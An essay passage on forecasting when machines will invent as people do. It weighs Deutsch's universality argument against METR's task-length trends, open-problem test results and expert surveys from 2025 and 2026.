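In his best-known forecast, made in 1950, Turing said he believed that in about fifty years people could program a computer with about a billion bits of storage to play the imitation game, his test by typed conversation. After five minutes, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly. A program could meet this standard by fooling three questioners in ten, without inventing anything. Turing did not derive the fifty years from universality. He called such beliefs conjectures, and thought they did no harm if people kept them separate from proved facts. Home computers had about a billion bits of memory by 2000, but no program met his standard.

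The American social scientist Herbert Simon was bolder. In a 1957 speech he said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He also predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years later than he predicted. When the theorem prediction came true depends on which theorems count as important.

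In the 2012 essay that the Oxford Martin School published in abridged form, Deutsch held that AGI must be possible, but that the field had made no progress in six decades and nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. He thought the obstacle was philosophical, because researchers misunderstood how people create knowledge and so did not know what the program had to do.

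Deutsch still thought it plausible that only one idea was missing, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". He reasoned that because people can create explanations and apes cannot, the information needed to do so must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. The two genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, which would fill about nine megabytes. But even a much shorter program can take an enormous time to find, as Levin's search shows, so the size of the missing idea doesn't determine when people will find it.

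Deutsch had not changed his mind by the end of 2025. Colwell (2025), in *David Deutsch*, reports him as saying that AGI was nowhere near and that existing language models were not the way to achieve it. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, he said that language models had perhaps doubled his writing speed. He thought they were going in a great direction, but one almost opposite to AGI. He said an AGI would need the one kind of program that nobody yet understands.

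Deutsch told Sana that a sign of progress would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, rather than something a machine did. Looking for such an explanation is reasonable if engineers, unlike evolution, have to understand intelligence before they can produce it.

On 24 September 2025, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, Deutsch and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed whether a future language model might solve quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence if the model could also explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. The mathematical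 results of 2026 do not meet this standard because people picked the problems.

### What the argument does to a probability

Suppose an engineer is unsure whether machines will ever invent as people do. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it is impossible in principle, a 24% chance that it happens by 2035, and a 56% chance that it happens later or is possible but never happens. Then somebody explains the universality argument to her.

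| | Impossible in principle | Success by 2035 | Possible, but later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she hears the argument | 20% | 24% | 56% |
| If it halves her doubts about possibility | 10% | 27% | 63% |
| If it convinces her completely | 0% | 30% | 70% |

If she is completely convinced, she has to split the 20% between the other two columns. The argument gives her no reason to favour either, so she divides each column's probability by 0.8, the probability she had given to success being possible. Success by 2035 rises from 24% to 30%, but the odds between the two columns are still 3 to 7.

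The argument makes more difference to someone who starts out more sceptical. If the engineer had given 90% to impossibility, 3% to success by 2035 and 7% to the rest, being completely convinced would also take her to 30% and 70%. Her probability of success by 2035 would have risen tenfold. The argument can therefore affect forecasts by removing one reason for expecting failure, but it can't help anyone judge whether success will come in 2035 or 2135.

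To change the odds of 3 to 7, she needs evidence that is more likely under one outcome than the other. Suppose a machine solves a famous problem, and she thinks this was twice as likely to happen by now if success is coming by 2035 than if it isn't. The odds become 6 to 7, and her probability of success by 2035 rises from 30% to about 46%. The "twice" is her own judgement of how strongly the evidence supports early success, and another engineer might reasonably choose a different number.

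### Four faulty inferences

Even if machines can in principle invent as people do, they may never do so. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, by Deutsch and Siskin, summarises a talk in which Deutsch called AGI inevitable, though very hard and with no sign of being imminent. Whether it is inevitable depends partly on whether people keep trying. If researchers had a 1% chance of success every year for ever, they would have a 63% chance of succeeding within a century and a 99% chance within five centuries. But if there were also a 1% chance each year that people would give up for good, perhaps because of a war or a ban, the chance of ever succeeding would be only about 50%.

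Deutsch's other views make this possibility hard to dismiss. He told Sana that the advance of knowledge is definitely not automatic, and that every creative society before the Enlightenment destroyed itself by impeding its ability to solve problems. Whether or not he is right about history, anyone who calls AGI inevitable has to assume that our society will not do the same.

Inferring that something will happen soon because it is possible is a bolder step. Van Rooij and colleagues object to it, quoting the philosopher Jerry Fodor: "Flying pigs are also possible in principle; possible in principle bakes no bread." Fodor wrote this in 2005 in reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose *So How Does the Mind Work?* had defended the theory that the mind is a system of "organs of computation" produced by natural selection.

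The comparison is a little unfair to believers in AGI, because pigs cannot fly, whereas brains invent things every day. But we cannot infer from brains how long it will take people to find a program that does the same, so Fodor's remark is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that the principle alone implies a date. Even when people have a design, building the machine can take a century. According to Turing, Babbage had all the essential ideas for a digital computer in the 1830s, but nobody completed a general-purpose one until the 1940s.

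Even if some program could invent as people do, it doesn't follow that training larger language models will produce it. Deutsch accepts the universality argument and rejects that method, without contradicting himself. Critics who show that language models cannot do something are likewise wrong if they conclude that no program can. The argument is equally consistent with language models providing most of what is needed and with their leading nowhere, so people have to judge the method by its results.

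Repeated failure is some evidence that success won't come soon, but critics sometimes wrongly infer from it that success is impossible. In his 2012 essay, Deutsch reports sixty years of failure and still holds that success is possible. A rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of success next year at 1/(n + 2) after n years of failure, which is 1 in 64 for the 62 years from 1950 to 2012. Under this rule, the chance shrinks with each failure but never reaches zero. The rule is crude because it treats all years alike. Failure is better evidence when people had what they needed to succeed, and for most of those years they may not have. Until 2008, no computer could do 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the brain.

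### What does inform a forecast

Forecasters can measure how quickly machines are improving and ask what would happen if the trend continued. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the figure was about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By spring 2026 it was at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The figure doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It has doubled faster more recently, every 4 to 4.5 months according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

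A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching that from 16 hours takes about 3.4 doublings. The table below shows when that would happen, counting from March 2026.

| Length of task | Doublings needed | If each takes 4 months | If each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
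| Five working years (10,000 hours) | 9.3 | Spring 2029 | Mid-2031 |

These dates depend on the trend continuing, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. The tasks are also mostly in software, with clear goals and answers that are easy to score. An engineer who spends five years on a new kind of valve has to decide along the way what she is trying to make. A program could in principle reach the bottom row of the table without being able to make such decisions. Still, new measurements could show within months that the trend had slowed, so the table can be corrected in a way that the universality argument can't.

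Success rates on open problems are a closer measure of invention. In the test that Adamczewski and Bloom designed, the best model solved two of 68 problems within its budget, or about 3%. With so few successes, the true rate for problems of this kind could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 10%. A single result also shows only how good a model is now. To forecast, we would need success rates and costs for several generations of models on equally hard problems. Each solution in that test cost about $10,000. If the price halved every year, it would be about $600 after four years. If it stayed the same, people might use such a machine only for problems that were very important to them.

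The need for experiments may slow some kinds of invention much more than others. Deutsch told Sana that a mathematician who thinks ten times as fast will do ten times as much thinking, but an astronomer who has to wait three years for satellite data will still wait three years. OpenAI's agents produced their proof about fluids in only 88 hours because they did not have to build or test anything.

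Suppose that developing a valve takes ten months of thinking and fourteen months of tests, including a year to see whether the metal corrodes. A machine that thought a hundred times as fast would finish the thinking in three days, but the project would still take just over fourteen months. The machine might need fewer physical tests if it designed them better or replaced some with simulations. Otherwise, a forecast about machines proving theorems can't simply be applied to valves, drugs or anything else that needs physical testing.

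### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

People who forecast AGI often mean different things by it. Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) criticises a commentary in *Nature* that declared AGI to be here already. The commentary's standard was enough breadth and depth across many subjects, not perfection. At about the same time, AGI was still far off by Deutsch's standard, which is the ability to create new explanations. Because their standards differ, Deutsch and the commentary disagree less about what machines can do than their conclusions about AGI suggest.

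The table below gives other forecasts. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, stated his in July 2026, and Exame's *Abundância ou catástrofe?* (2026) ("Abundance or catastrophe?") quotes his definition. t3n's *AGI ist bis 2030 erreicht* (2026) ("AGI will be achieved by 2030") reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's estimate. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, in April and May 2026. OpenAI gave its target in *Research acceleration* in September 2026.

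| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | A system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain | Probably within a few years |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Superforecasters | A machine better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2047 (median, if before 2100) |
| Expert panel | The same | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |
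| Brooks | AGI | Perhaps not for about 300 years |

OpenAI's target describes what the company is trying to do, and its product would automate only one profession. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. People still direct it and set research priorities. Hassabis's company is building the technology he is forecasting, which gives him inside knowledge and a reason to sound optimistic. He also says that nobody knows for certain what will happen.

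The expert panel has less at stake, and its demanding definition partly explains its later date. But the institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The panel's figures also show how little the universality argument could change a forecast. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and the median date if it did was 2050, so the chance by 2050 was roughly half of 80%, or 40%. The other 20% covers both "impossible" and "possible, but not this century". Even if the experts meant all of it as "impossible", and the argument then convinced them completely, the chance by 2050 would rise only from 40% to 50%, and the median date would still be 2050.
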